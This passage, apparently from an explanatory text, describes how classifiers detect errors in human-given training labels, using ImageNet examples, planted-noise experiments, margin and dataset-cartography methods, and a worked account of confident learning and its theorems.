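# Machine learning models that detect errors in their own human training labels

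## What is a label error, and what counts as an independent check?

Label-error detection uses a machine learning model to find mistakes in the labels that people gave to a dataset, often the one the model learned from. People first sort many examples (photographs, film reviews, sound clips) into a fixed list of classes. A program called a classifier then learns to sort new examples the same way. An example's given label is the one the dataset records for it. Its true label is the one it should have under the dataset's class definitions, and a label error is a given label that differs from the true label. Methods for finding label errors assume that a true label exists. This is easy to accept for a photograph of a snake, but philosophers disagree about whether it holds for moral labels, which record evaluative verdicts such as cruel, wrong or acceptable.

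During training, a classifier computes a probability for every class on each example, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the given label gets a higher probability next time. After many rounds, the model can be given a new photograph and return, say, 0.85 for "tiger", 0.10 for "tiger cat" and the remaining 0.05 spread over the other classes. These predicted probabilities, which add up to one, express how strongly the model favours each class, but they need not match how often it is right. To measure that, developers keep some examples out of training as a test set and count how often the model's top class matches the given label. A held-out prediction is a prediction for an example that the model did not train on.

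Test labels usually come from the same process as training labels, but researchers tend to treat them as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) call this a fallacy in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If a test label is wrong, a model that classifies the image correctly is marked wrong.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Much of the evidence about label errors concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet* (2009) and that grew to over 14 million images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part used in an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so most researchers use the validation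 set as their test set. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry failed to put the given label among its five best guesses on 28.2% of images in 2010 and on 2.25% in 2017, a rate low enough to make mistakes in the labels hard to ignore.

ImageNet's labels started as search terms. The team took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and defines each set. For every class, they sent the synonyms to image search engines, in English and in translation. Only about one result in ten showed the right object, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove the rest. Each worker saw a batch of candidate images, the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. The team kept an image if a convincing majority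 of workers voted yes. Harder classes needed more votes, because two yes votes out of two gave 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat".

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject a label already set by the search query, without knowing what the other 999 classes were. Tsipras and colleagues put the same kind of leading question to new workers about 10,000 validation images, but asked about several candidate classes for each image. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Many of ImageNet's "human" labels are therefore labels that came from a search engine and that workers did not reject.

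### Five things that go by one name

The simplest kind of label error is a slip. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "pier", but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that it shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, and no pier. Nobody can now tell whether the search engine or a worker caused the error, but a second look is enough to catch it. Slips are random errors, meaning that they do not recur on similar examples. Tsipras and colleagues found that no worker accepted the given label for 150 of their 10,000 images, which they attributed to probable mistakes in creating the dataset.

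A shared misconception is harder to catch. ImageNet has a class for the black-footed ferret, a rare wild species of North America. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had an expert check the class's 50 validation images. One showed a black-footed ferret, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. WordNet lists plain "ferret" as a synonym for the class, which probably explains why the image search returned pets and workers accepted them. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on similar examples because the annotators went wrong for the same reason.

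Some given labels are right but incomplete. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" in which at least eleven other ImageNet classes are visible, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A model that answers "desk" is right about the picture but scores zero. Estimates of how common such images are depend partly on how thoroughly annotators search. Earlier projects put them at between 11.0% and 21.6% of the validation set, and Volkov and colleagues at 33.3%. Their annotators first tried to label every object they could find, but stopped trying when they reached objects a few dozen pixels wide, which a person can recognise only from the surroundings.

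Other images have no correct label on the list. Every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no kayak class. Kisel and colleagues tested these images with a model that matches pictures to class names. The model recognised 48% of them when the class was named "canoe" and all of them when it was named "kayak". One could count this as fifty wrong labels or as one badly named class. Volkov and colleagues, who revised class names and definitions as they worked, found that 3.8% of validation images show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which starts from the same re-annotation (a fresh labelling of the same examples), counts 2,597 images without a class, or 5.2%.

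The classes themselves can also be defective. ImageNet lists "maillot" twice. WordNet defines one maillot as "tights for dancers or gymnasts" and the other as a one-piece bathing suit, but the workers saw overlapping names. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points to pairs that are effectively duplicates despite their different names, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but that meaning was lost in ImageNet. Someone has to merge or redefine such classes, because careful labelling alone can't fix them.

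Only the slip and the shared misconception fit the strict definition of a label error, in which the example has one true label and the dataset records another. Published counts often include the other kinds too. Northcutt and colleagues searched for errors with confident learning, a method that uses held-out predictions and per-class thresholds, and asked workers to review what it found. On ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 given labels. A majority agreed on the model's suggestion instead in 1,428 of these cases, slightly under half. They saw both classes in the image in 597 cases, saw neither in 293, and reached no majority in 598.

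A flag is a model's verdict that a label is probably wrong, before anyone has checked it. Flags are evaluated by their precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and their recall, the share of wrong labels that are flagged. Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody has to find the wrong labels that the model missed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues to measure recall for AI judges on a selection of ImageNet validation images. The judges' joint verdict had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68, so it missed about a third of the wrong labels.

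### The puzzle and the first attempts

A classifier learns what ferrets look like only from pictures that somebody labelled "ferret", so it is surprising that it can correct some of those labels. When the model's prediction differs from a label, somebody has to decide which is right, and that person may hold the same misconception that produced the label.

Researchers were already using models to clean data in the 1990s. Guyon, Matic and Vapnik (1996), in *Discovering Informative Patterns and Data Cleaning*, scored how unusual each example was and passed the most unusual ones to a human expert, who decided whether the label was wrong or the example was just unusual. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used classifiers instead of an expert. They split the training data into parts, trained several classifiers on all parts but one, and had these classifiers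 vote on the labels in the remaining part. They discarded the examples whose labels lost the vote and trained a final classifier on the rest. One of their five datasets held satellite measurements of vegetation, a field where three maps of the world's land cover agreed on only about 20% of the land surface. With errors planted in 14.2% of the training labels, a simple classifier got 76.5% of the test locations right. After a majority-vote filter it got 85.0%, close to the 87.3% it reached with no planted errors.

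Brodley and Friedl introduced label errors at random between pairs of classes that experts thought were easy to confuse, so their result provides little evidence about misconceptions that every annotator shares. They warned that if one process labelled all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set, and a high score may only mean that the model has learned those errors well.

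### What makes a check independent

An independent check is a test of a label whose own mistakes do not come from the causes that produced the label's mistakes. The reason for asking this much is arithmetical. Take two checks, each of which gives the wrong answer on 10% of yes-or-no items. The chance that both are wrong about an item is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

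If the errors are independent, the second factor is still 10%, and both checks are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of items. If a single cause produces all the errors, the second check fails wherever the first one does. The second factor is then 100%, and both are wrong on 10% of items. In between, suppose that a shared cause accounts for half of each check's errors, and that the other half arise independently on the remaining items. For 1,000 items, rounded, the three cases look like this:

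| Cause of the errors | Both right | Both wrong | Checks disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 853 | 53 | 95 | 5.8% |
| Fully shared | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

When two checks make independent errors, an answer that both give is wrong about once in 80 cases, so their agreement is strong evidence. The second check adds nothing if the errors are fully shared. This is the worst case, but it looks like the best from outside because the checks never disagree. Even a half-shared cause of error removes about half of the benefit of a second check.

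Adding more people does not solve this. If five workers each err on 10% of items independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.9%. If they all err on the same items, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single worker. Volkov and colleagues likewise note that majority votes in crowd labelling reduce random errors but leave systematic ones in place. They also cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels on fine-grained categories.

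ImageNet's own quality control may have run into this problem. Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people verify images from a random sample of classes, and reported that 99.7% of the labels were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five errors, which also gives 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in the validation set at about 12%, including images with no valid class. Chance in sampling cannot explain the gap, because the organisers divided the newly collected images between the validation and test sets at random. Stricter definitions explain some of it, and the rest probably comes from how the checkers were asked. If the early checkers also judged one proposed label at a time, they would have accepted the mislabelled pet ferrets for the same reasons as the first workers, and their errors would not have been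 independent even though they were different people.

Volkov and colleagues found a better check for one photograph of a snake, which ImageNet had labeled "Saharan horned viper". That species and the sidewinder, a rattlesnake of the American deserts, evolved separately into nearly the same shape, and most people cannot tell them apart. The annotators reviewing the label ran a reverse image search, traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder". This check could also fail, since the biologist might have taken the photograph elsewhere. But it relied on where the photographer works, so it was unaffected by the resemblance between the two snakes that probably misled the original annotators.

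## How can a model trained on wrong labels notice that they are wrong?

A classifier can predict a different label from the one it was given for an image because its prediction depends mostly on the labels of other images that resemble it. It learns only from the images and their given labels, including the wrong ones. It has no evidence from outside the dataset, such as where a wildlife biologist lived, which could settle the label of a snake photograph.

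### Pooling the labels of similar examples

Suppose that a model is too small to memorise its training examples one by one. It has to rely on features that many images share, such as stripes or the shape of a head, so it gives nearly the same answer to images with nearly the same features. Take 25 similar photographs of tigers, of which people labelled 20 "tiger" and 5 "tiger cat". The model must return one set of probabilities for all of them. Training looks for the probabilities with the lowest loss, a penalty that in most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability of the given label. Averaged over the 25 photographs, with p for the model's probability, it is

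loss = −0.8 × log p(tiger) − 0.2 × log p(tiger cat).

The average loss over the group is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of the two labels, at p(tiger) = 0.8 and p(tiger cat) = 0.2. The model's top class is then "tiger" for all 25 photographs, including the five labeled "tiger cat". Those five also have a much higher loss (1.61 each) than the other 20 (0.22 each).

In effect the model takes a vote among similar examples, and the vote can be much more reliable than the individual labels. Suppose that there are two classes, that each label is right with probability 0.8, and that errors are independent. The majority of 25 labels is wrong only if at least 13 of them are:

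P(majority wrong) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 13 to 25 ≈ 0.0004,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 25. A single label is wrong in 20% of cases and the majority in about 0.04%. Smaller groups gain much less: the majority is wrong in 2.0% of cases with nine labels and in 5.8% with five.

The calculation depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the right label is the most common one among similar examples. If each label is right with probability 0.6, the majority of 25 labels is wrong in 15% of cases, and at 0.4 it is wrong in 85%. With more than two classes, the right label can be the most common even if fewer than half of the examples have it, provided that the wrong labels are spread over several classes.

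The other condition is that errors do not cluster in the same group of similar examples. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 images in 40 groups of 25, with 200 of the labels (20%) wrong. If the errors fall at random, most labels in every group will most likely be correct. If the errors fill eight whole groups, the model learns the wrong answer for all eight and flags none of the 200 errors.

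### Experiments with planted errors

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Who Said What* by training a small network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before training, they changed each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other nine digits. Each image then kept the same label throughout training, so the network could not average out the errors across several labels for the same image. The network misclassified 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

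When 80% of the labels are wrong, the right digit still has 20% of the labels in each group, and every wrong digit has about 9%, so the first condition holds. Guan and colleagues also used information theory to calculate that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, carry about as much information as 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) went further in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept one correct label for each MNIST image and added up to 100 random ones, and their best network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one across the images of each digit. Suppose that a digit has 6,000 images, each with 100 random labels. The random labels name each of the ten digits about 60,000 times, and the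 correct labels add 6,000 to the right one. Chance moves these totals by only a few hundred, much less than the 6,000 added by the correct labels.

The same experiments show when pooling fails. Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class increasingly common among the added labels. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with purely random errors until the wrong class was nearly as common as the right one. More noise also required more data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

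Real annotators are harder to study because nobody knows the true labels for certain. Guan and colleagues also used 126,522 photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists had graded on a five-point scale for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave an image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Because doctors contradict themselves, some of their errors are random rather than the result of a fixed misconception, and pooling grades should reduce the random ones. The researchers trained a network to predict each doctor's grades separately and then combined the predictions, giving some doctors more weight. Measured against grades that three retina specialists had agreed on, this network had an error rate of 20.58%, compared with 23.83% for a network trained on the doctors' average opinion. The doctors themselves were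 not tested this way, so only the experiment with digits shows that a network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

The model discussed so far was too small to memorise its examples, but modern networks can memorise theirs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with 1.6 million adjustable numbers learned all 50,000 random training labels perfectly. It was right on 9.78% of test images, about as often as a guess. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. A network like these can therefore learn to call one tiger photograph a "tiger cat" without changing its answer for other tigers. Its prediction for that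 photograph then agrees with the wrong label, so comparing the two no longer reveals the error.

The method can work because networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as it learned the wrong ones. In another experiment, they trained networks from 100 random starting points, each for a single pass through the data. With real labels, the networks classified many images correctly every time and others incorrectly every time. With random labels, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly, as one would expect if the network has to learn each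 one separately.

A model can probably notice wrong labels because of how training combines examples. Each example pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction, called its gradient, and training moves them by the average over a batch of examples. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that early in training, gradients from wrong labels point in conflicting directions and partly cancel, while gradients from examples that share a pattern add up. Rolnick and colleagues explained their results the same way, and found that larger batches, in which more of the noise can cancel, made training more robust to wrong labels.

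Mathematicians can analyse the process in deep linear networks because these are simple. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that such networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and memorise noise late. There is no equally complete account for ordinary networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a model can fit its training data perfectly and also predict new data well.

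Detecting label errors does not require a full answer. It requires predictions made before the model has memorised the labels being checked. Two simple ways to get them are to keep an example out of training or to record the model's predictions during training.

### Held-out predictions

Brodley and Friedl split the dataset so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. With five parts, each of five models trains on four parts and predicts the labels of the fifth. An example is suspicious if the model gives its label a low probability or prefers another class. Training all five models takes about four times the computation of one ordinary run, since each uses 80% of the data.

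A model may give a label a low probability because the label is wrong, but also because the object is half hidden or is a rare breed with few similar examples to learn from. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how often each happens on ImageNet's validation images, using classifiers trained on the separate training set. A single standard network disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of the images. According to the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues, 28% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images, so most of the disagreements were the network's own mistakes.

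Requiring more models to disagree with a label raises the precision of the flags but lowers their recall. All 66 classifiers in one group misclassified the same 1,892 images, of which 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object. Going by these shares, the single network's errors include roughly 60% of all the wrong labels, while the unanimous errors include only about a fifth.

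Unanimity was only slightly better than a simpler score, the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to an image's label. Among an equal number of images with the lowest averages, 58% had wrong labels. About three quarters of these images were also in the unanimous set.

### Margins and confidence during training

Recording a model's answers during training is cheaper. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from the scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The margin of an example after a given pass through the data is

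margin = score of the given label − highest score of any other class.

The area under the margin is the average of this number over all passes. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", its own gradient pushes its "dog" score up, while the correctly labelled birds push its "bird" score up. The "bird" score stays higher for most of the training, so the average is negative. For a dog of an uncommon breed, the "dog" score also rises slowly at first, but the other dogs push it up too, and it eventually becomes the highest.

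This does not separate the two cases completely. When Pleiss and colleagues planted errors in 40% of the labels of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative average, so a cut-off at zero would have wrongly flagged them.

Adding a fake class to the training data gives a better cut-off. A random sample of training images is moved into this class, so every label in it is wrong. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins show what memorised errors look like in this dataset. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the fake examples' average margins, and the method flags every other example at or below it. A second run with a different sample covers the images that were in the fake class the first time. Both runs stop about halfway, before much memorisation sets in, so together they take about as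 much computation as one ordinary training run.

On a set of about 100,000 web images labelled only by search query, the method flagged 17.8%. Removing these images before training lowered a network's test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, the method flagged only 2.7% of the training images, and removing them brought no improvement. Pleiss and colleagues attributed the low number to ImageNet's rigorous annotation. The later re-annotation makes this doubtful, because if the training labels are about as bad as the validation labels, the method missed most of the errors. The method is weakest where errors are systematic. When 40% of the images in each class carried the label of one particular other class, its recall dropped sharply.

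*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) plots examples on a map using two numbers that also come from a single training run. An example's confidence is the average probability the model gives its assigned label over all passes through the data, and its variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy for the model. The model's predictions keep changing on examples with high variability. When both numbers are low, the model gives the label a low probability throughout training, and wrong labels tend to be among these examples.

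One mislabeled example comes from WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences. In it, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was sloppy because one of them was careless, and the blank is the careless person's name. The dataset gives the answer as Amy, but it should be Cynthia.

To test the idea, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, choosing examples that had been easy for the model. After retraining, confidence alone perfectly separated the flipped labels from the untouched ones. They then applied the same rule to the original labels, and two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the given labels or the model's predictions. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. The flags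 were informative, but much less accurate than on the flipped labels, even with ambiguous examples counted as successes.

Mistaking hard examples for mislabeled ones does the most harm when people delete everything a method flags. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the third of WinoGrande with the lowest confidence. It answered 77.9% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on a random third. Many of the low-confidence examples were evidently labeled correctly and more useful for training than average.

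### Neighbours and influence

Another method compares each image's label directly with the labels of similar images. An existing network, often trained on other data, turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its features. A program then finds the images with the closest lists, perhaps the nearest 25, and counts how many share the given label. If few do, the label may be wrong.

This approach takes only one pass of the data through the network and a search for neighbours, with no training. However, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that such methods depend on a model from outside the dataset. The features determine which images count as similar. If they capture the background more than the animal, a correctly labelled seal on a beach will be grouped with images of bathers. Rare breeds cause the same problem here as with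 held-out predictions, because the nearest neighbours of a rare breed may all belong to a more common breed.

The influence of a training example is how much the model's predictions for other examples change when that example is removed from training. A wrong label pulls the predictions for similar examples away from their own labels, so removing it should lower the loss on them. Calculating influence exactly requires a new training run for every example, or 1.28 million runs for ImageNet. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the change from derivatives of the loss, but for large networks the estimate is approximate and still takes a lot of computation. Swayamdipta and colleagues list influence functions among the known tools for finding wrong labels, along with Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many different subsets of the data and so need even more computation.

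Arpit and colleagues measured something close to influence, namely how much a small change to one training example would affect the loss later on. With real images, only some examples had a large effect. When random noise replaced the images, nearly all did, probably because the network had to learn each one individually. But the network also has to learn an unusual example individually when its label is correct, so high influence alone cannot show that a label is wrong. Tracing the effect back through the steps of training also seems to take a lot of computation, as the experiment used only a small network, with two layers of 16 units, and 1,000 shrunken images of digits.

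### How the detectors compare

Pickler and colleagues compared more than twenty ways of scoring examples, all based on predictions from ordinary training. Each method flagged as many examples as the dataset had wrong labels, so its precision equaled its recall. If a method missed 20% of the wrong labels, 20% of the examples it flagged had correct labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that four of the methods missed. "Averaged margin" is a new combination that averages the predicted probabilities over training before computing a margin. The held-out column uses the margin of a single held-out prediction.

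| Dataset and source of errors | Wrong labels | Area under the margin | Cartography confidence | Averaged margin | Held-out margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planted at random | 20% | 7 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, planted between pairs of classes | 20% | 8 | 8 | 6 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators, labels combined | 9% | 24 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators, worst labels | 40% | 13 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
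| Clothing1M, images from the web | 38% | 29 | 32 | 28 | 31 |
| Food-101N, images from the web | 19% | 38 | 33 | 35 | 47 |

No method was best in every test, but the averaged margin was always among the best. Held-out predictions did worse than one might expect, since they rule out memorisation by design. Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons: each model trains on less data, and scores from different models may not be comparable. They also stopped training their networks early enough to avoid most memorisation. When a network had memorised its errors, they were harder to detect from its final loss. On a table of human activity measurements with 20% planted errors, the loss at the end of training missed 34% of them, while the loss averaged over training missed 5%.

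Human errors were harder to find than planted ones. Part of the gap comes from the different error rates in the table's rows. When few labels are wrong, fewer examples are flagged, but there are just as many hard, correctly labeled examples that could be flagged by mistake. Pleiss and colleagues also found low error rates the most difficult. But error rate doesn't explain the whole gap. The averaged margin missed 6% of the errors when half of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, and 13% when people had mislabeled 40% of the same images. Random errors meet both conditions of the pooling argument almost by construction, whereas people tend to confuse particular classes, often on the same kinds of image.

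The gap also appears in object detection, where a label is a box drawn around each object and the most commonly reported error is a missing box. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that label-error detection methods failed to find up to 66% of the recoverable missing boxes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested three published methods on real errors that people had validated, whereas earlier work had mainly used planted errors. All three methods struggled.

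Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, instead trained a second network to recognise errors. They deleted some object labels, changed the class of others and added labels for objects that weren't there, then showed the network each image with the altered labels and an ordinary model's prediction. With this method they found 459 real errors in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. However, the errors used for training were random and not based on the mistakes people tend to make.

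## How does confident learning find and count label errors?

Pickler and colleagues set every detector to flag exactly as many examples as the dataset had wrong labels. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows that number. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presented a method that estimates it and picks out the suspect labels. The method counts how many examples with each given label seem to belong to each class, then converts the counts into a table of estimated error rates. The researchers released it as a free program called cleanlab. Once a model has made its predictions, finding the errors in ImageNet's training set takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

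### What goes in

The method uses only the given label of every example and a held-out probability for every class on every example, so it works with any classifier that returns probabilities and with any kind of data. In most of their experiments, Northcutt and colleagues got these probabilities by splitting the data into four parts. For a collection of over a million web images, they instead used a network already trained on ImageNet but not on the collection or its labels.

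Confident learning needs held-out predictions because a network can memorise the labels it was trained on. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on human labels for CIFAR-10, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, so almost no errors were visible. Most of the detectors that Pickler and colleagues compared work better with predictions recorded during training, but confident learning does not.

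### Thresholds and counts

Confident learning first computes a threshold for each class. It takes all examples with that given label and averages the probability that the model gives to the class:

threshold of class j = average of p(j) over the examples labelled j.

An example reaches the threshold for class j if the model's predicted probability that it belongs to class j is at least the average for examples labelled j. The method then counts the example as a member of class j, whatever its given label. If the example reaches the thresholds for several classes, the method counts it in the most probable of them. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count.

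For example, a dataset might contain five photographs labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog". For the "cat" photographs, the held-out values of p(cat) are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average, 0.7, is the threshold for "cat". For the "dog" photographs, the held-out values of p(dog) are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the threshold for "dog" is their average, 0.5.

| Given label | Photographs | p(cat) | p(dog) | Counted as |
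|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat |
| cat | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |
| cat | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| dog | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | dog |
| dog | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | dog |
| dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | left out |
| dog | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |

The default version of the method flags the two photographs that were counted under a class other than their label. Comparing each label with the more likely class would have flagged three, because the photograph with p(cat) = 0.6 is slightly more likely to be a cat than a dog by the model's estimate. The thresholds exclude it because 0.6 is low for a cat in this dataset and 0.4 is low for a dog.

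The two thresholds add up to 1.2, so a photograph with p(cat) between 0.5 and 0.7 reaches neither. If thresholds add up to less than 1, a photograph can reach both. With a thousand classes, both situations can occur. An image that belongs to none of the classes may get a low probability for all of them, in which case the method does not assign it to any.

### From counts to an error rate

The table of counts is called the confident joint. Its rows are the given labels and its columns are the classes that the method assigned. In the example, the row for "cat" is (4, 1) and the row for "dog" is (1, 3). These counts add up to nine, so the next step scales each row to the number of examples that have its label, and divides by the size of the dataset:

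estimated share with label i and true class j = (count in cell i, j ÷ total of row i) × (examples labelled i ÷ all examples).

The "cat" row already adds up to five. The "dog" row adds up to four, so scaling turns it into 1.25 and 3.75. Divided by ten, the estimates are as follows:

| Given label | True class cat | True class dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 40% | 10% |
| dog | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The two cells in which label and class differ add up to an estimated error rate of 22.5%, or 2.25 photographs out of ten. The extra 0.25 comes from the photograph that the method left out. Because one of the four counted photographs with the same label was mislabeled, scaling gives the omitted one a one-in-four chance of being mislabeled too. This is a rough guess, since the method leaves out the photographs that the model classifies with the least confidence.

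The columns of the same table show that 52.5% of the photographs are probably cats, although only half are labelled "cat". Of the estimated cats, 12.5 ÷ 52.5, or about 24%, are labelled "dog". In a large dataset, the biggest cells off the diagonal show which classes people confuse or which class definitions are at fault. For ImageNet's training set, one of the ten biggest such cells held 416 images labelled "horned viper" that the method counted as sidewinders. The snake photograph that the annotators traced to Utah involved the same confusion.

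### Ranking and removing

Northcutt and colleagues tested five ways of deciding which labels to flag. The simplest flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label, with no thresholds. The default flags the examples counted off the diagonal of the confident joint. Two others use the scaled table only to decide how many labels to flag, and choose them by ranking:

- Pruning by class takes the estimated number of errors among the examples labelled i, and flags that many with the lowest p(i).
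- Pruning by noise rate does this separately for each pair of classes. If the table estimates that 50 examples labelled "cat" are dogs, it flags the 50 with the largest p(dog) − p(cat).

The fifth way flags only the labels that both ranking methods select. In the example with ten photographs, every way except the simplest flags the same two, since 1.25 rounds to one. The results can differ when there are more classes. If a photograph of a cat is blurred and the model gives every animal a little probability, p(cat) is low, so pruning by class may select its label. Pruning by noise rate probably won't, because no other class has a high probability.

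A person can then review the flagged labels, starting with those whose predicted probability is furthest below that of the most likely other class. Northcutt and colleagues instead removed the flagged examples automatically and trained a new model on the remaining data. This removed a larger share of some classes than others, so they gave the remaining examples of those classes more weight. In the example, four correctly labelled cats remain out of an estimated 5.25, so each counts 5.25 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.31 times in the loss.

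### Why each class has its own threshold

Networks are often overconfident, and more so about some classes than others. In an extreme case, a model might raise p(dog) so much that "dog" becomes the top class for every photograph. Flagging every label that differs from the top class would then flag every label except "dog". Confident learning instead counts a photograph as a dog only if its p(dog) reaches a threshold, the average p(dog) among photographs labelled "dog". The overconfidence raises that average too, so a photograph needs a higher p(dog) to count.

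This is easy to show when the distortion is linear. Suppose the model outputs a × p + b instead of the right probability p for a class, where a and b are constants and a > 0. The threshold is an average of these outputs, so it changes from t to a × t + b. The output reaches the new threshold exactly when p reaches t, so no comparison changes.

Classes of unequal size cause a similar problem. Suppose a dataset has 900 photographs labelled "dog" and 100 labelled "wolf", and the model, trained on few wolves, gives them an average p(wolf) of only 0.4. It would classify many of the wolves as dogs. With a threshold of 0.4 for wolves and perhaps 0.95 for dogs, a wolf with p(wolf) = 0.45 counts as a wolf and keeps its label. But because the wolf threshold is low, the method would also flag a husky correctly labelled "dog" as a wolf if its p(wolf) were also 0.45.

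On real data of this kind, the thresholds made little difference. Northcutt and colleagues used about ten million Amazon reviews, of which 79% gave five stars, 12% three stars and 9% one star. They built training sets of a million reviews that included all those flagged in the full training data, so that an estimated 24% of the labels were wrong. After 50 training passes, a simple classifier trained on a whole set predicted 84.4% of the test ratings correctly. Removing the reviews flagged by the default method raised this to 90.1%, and removing every review whose top class differed from its rating raised it to 90.0%. With fewer passes or less data, using the thresholds improved accuracy over the top-class method by about one percentage point at most. The default method did remove fewer reviews, about 246,000 instead of 291,000.

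### What the theorems guarantee

Confident learning assumes that every example has a true label and that the chance of each error depends only on that label. If people mistake 5% of wolves for dogs, every photograph of a wolf must have the same 5% chance of being labeled "dog", whether it shows the animal's face in daylight or its back in fog. Real errors rarely work like this, and Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that there are exceptions, but the assumption allows exact results.

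A model that learns from given labels predicts given labels, errors included. If people label 90% of cats "cat" and 10% "dog", the ideal model returns 0.9 and 0.1 for every cat. The first theorem says that confident learning then finds every label error and flags no correct label, provided that two conditions hold for every class:

- The correct label is the most probable one for members of the class. Cats get the label "cat" more often than any other label.
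- The label is more common among members of the class than among members of any other. A cat is more likely to get the label "cat" than a dog is.

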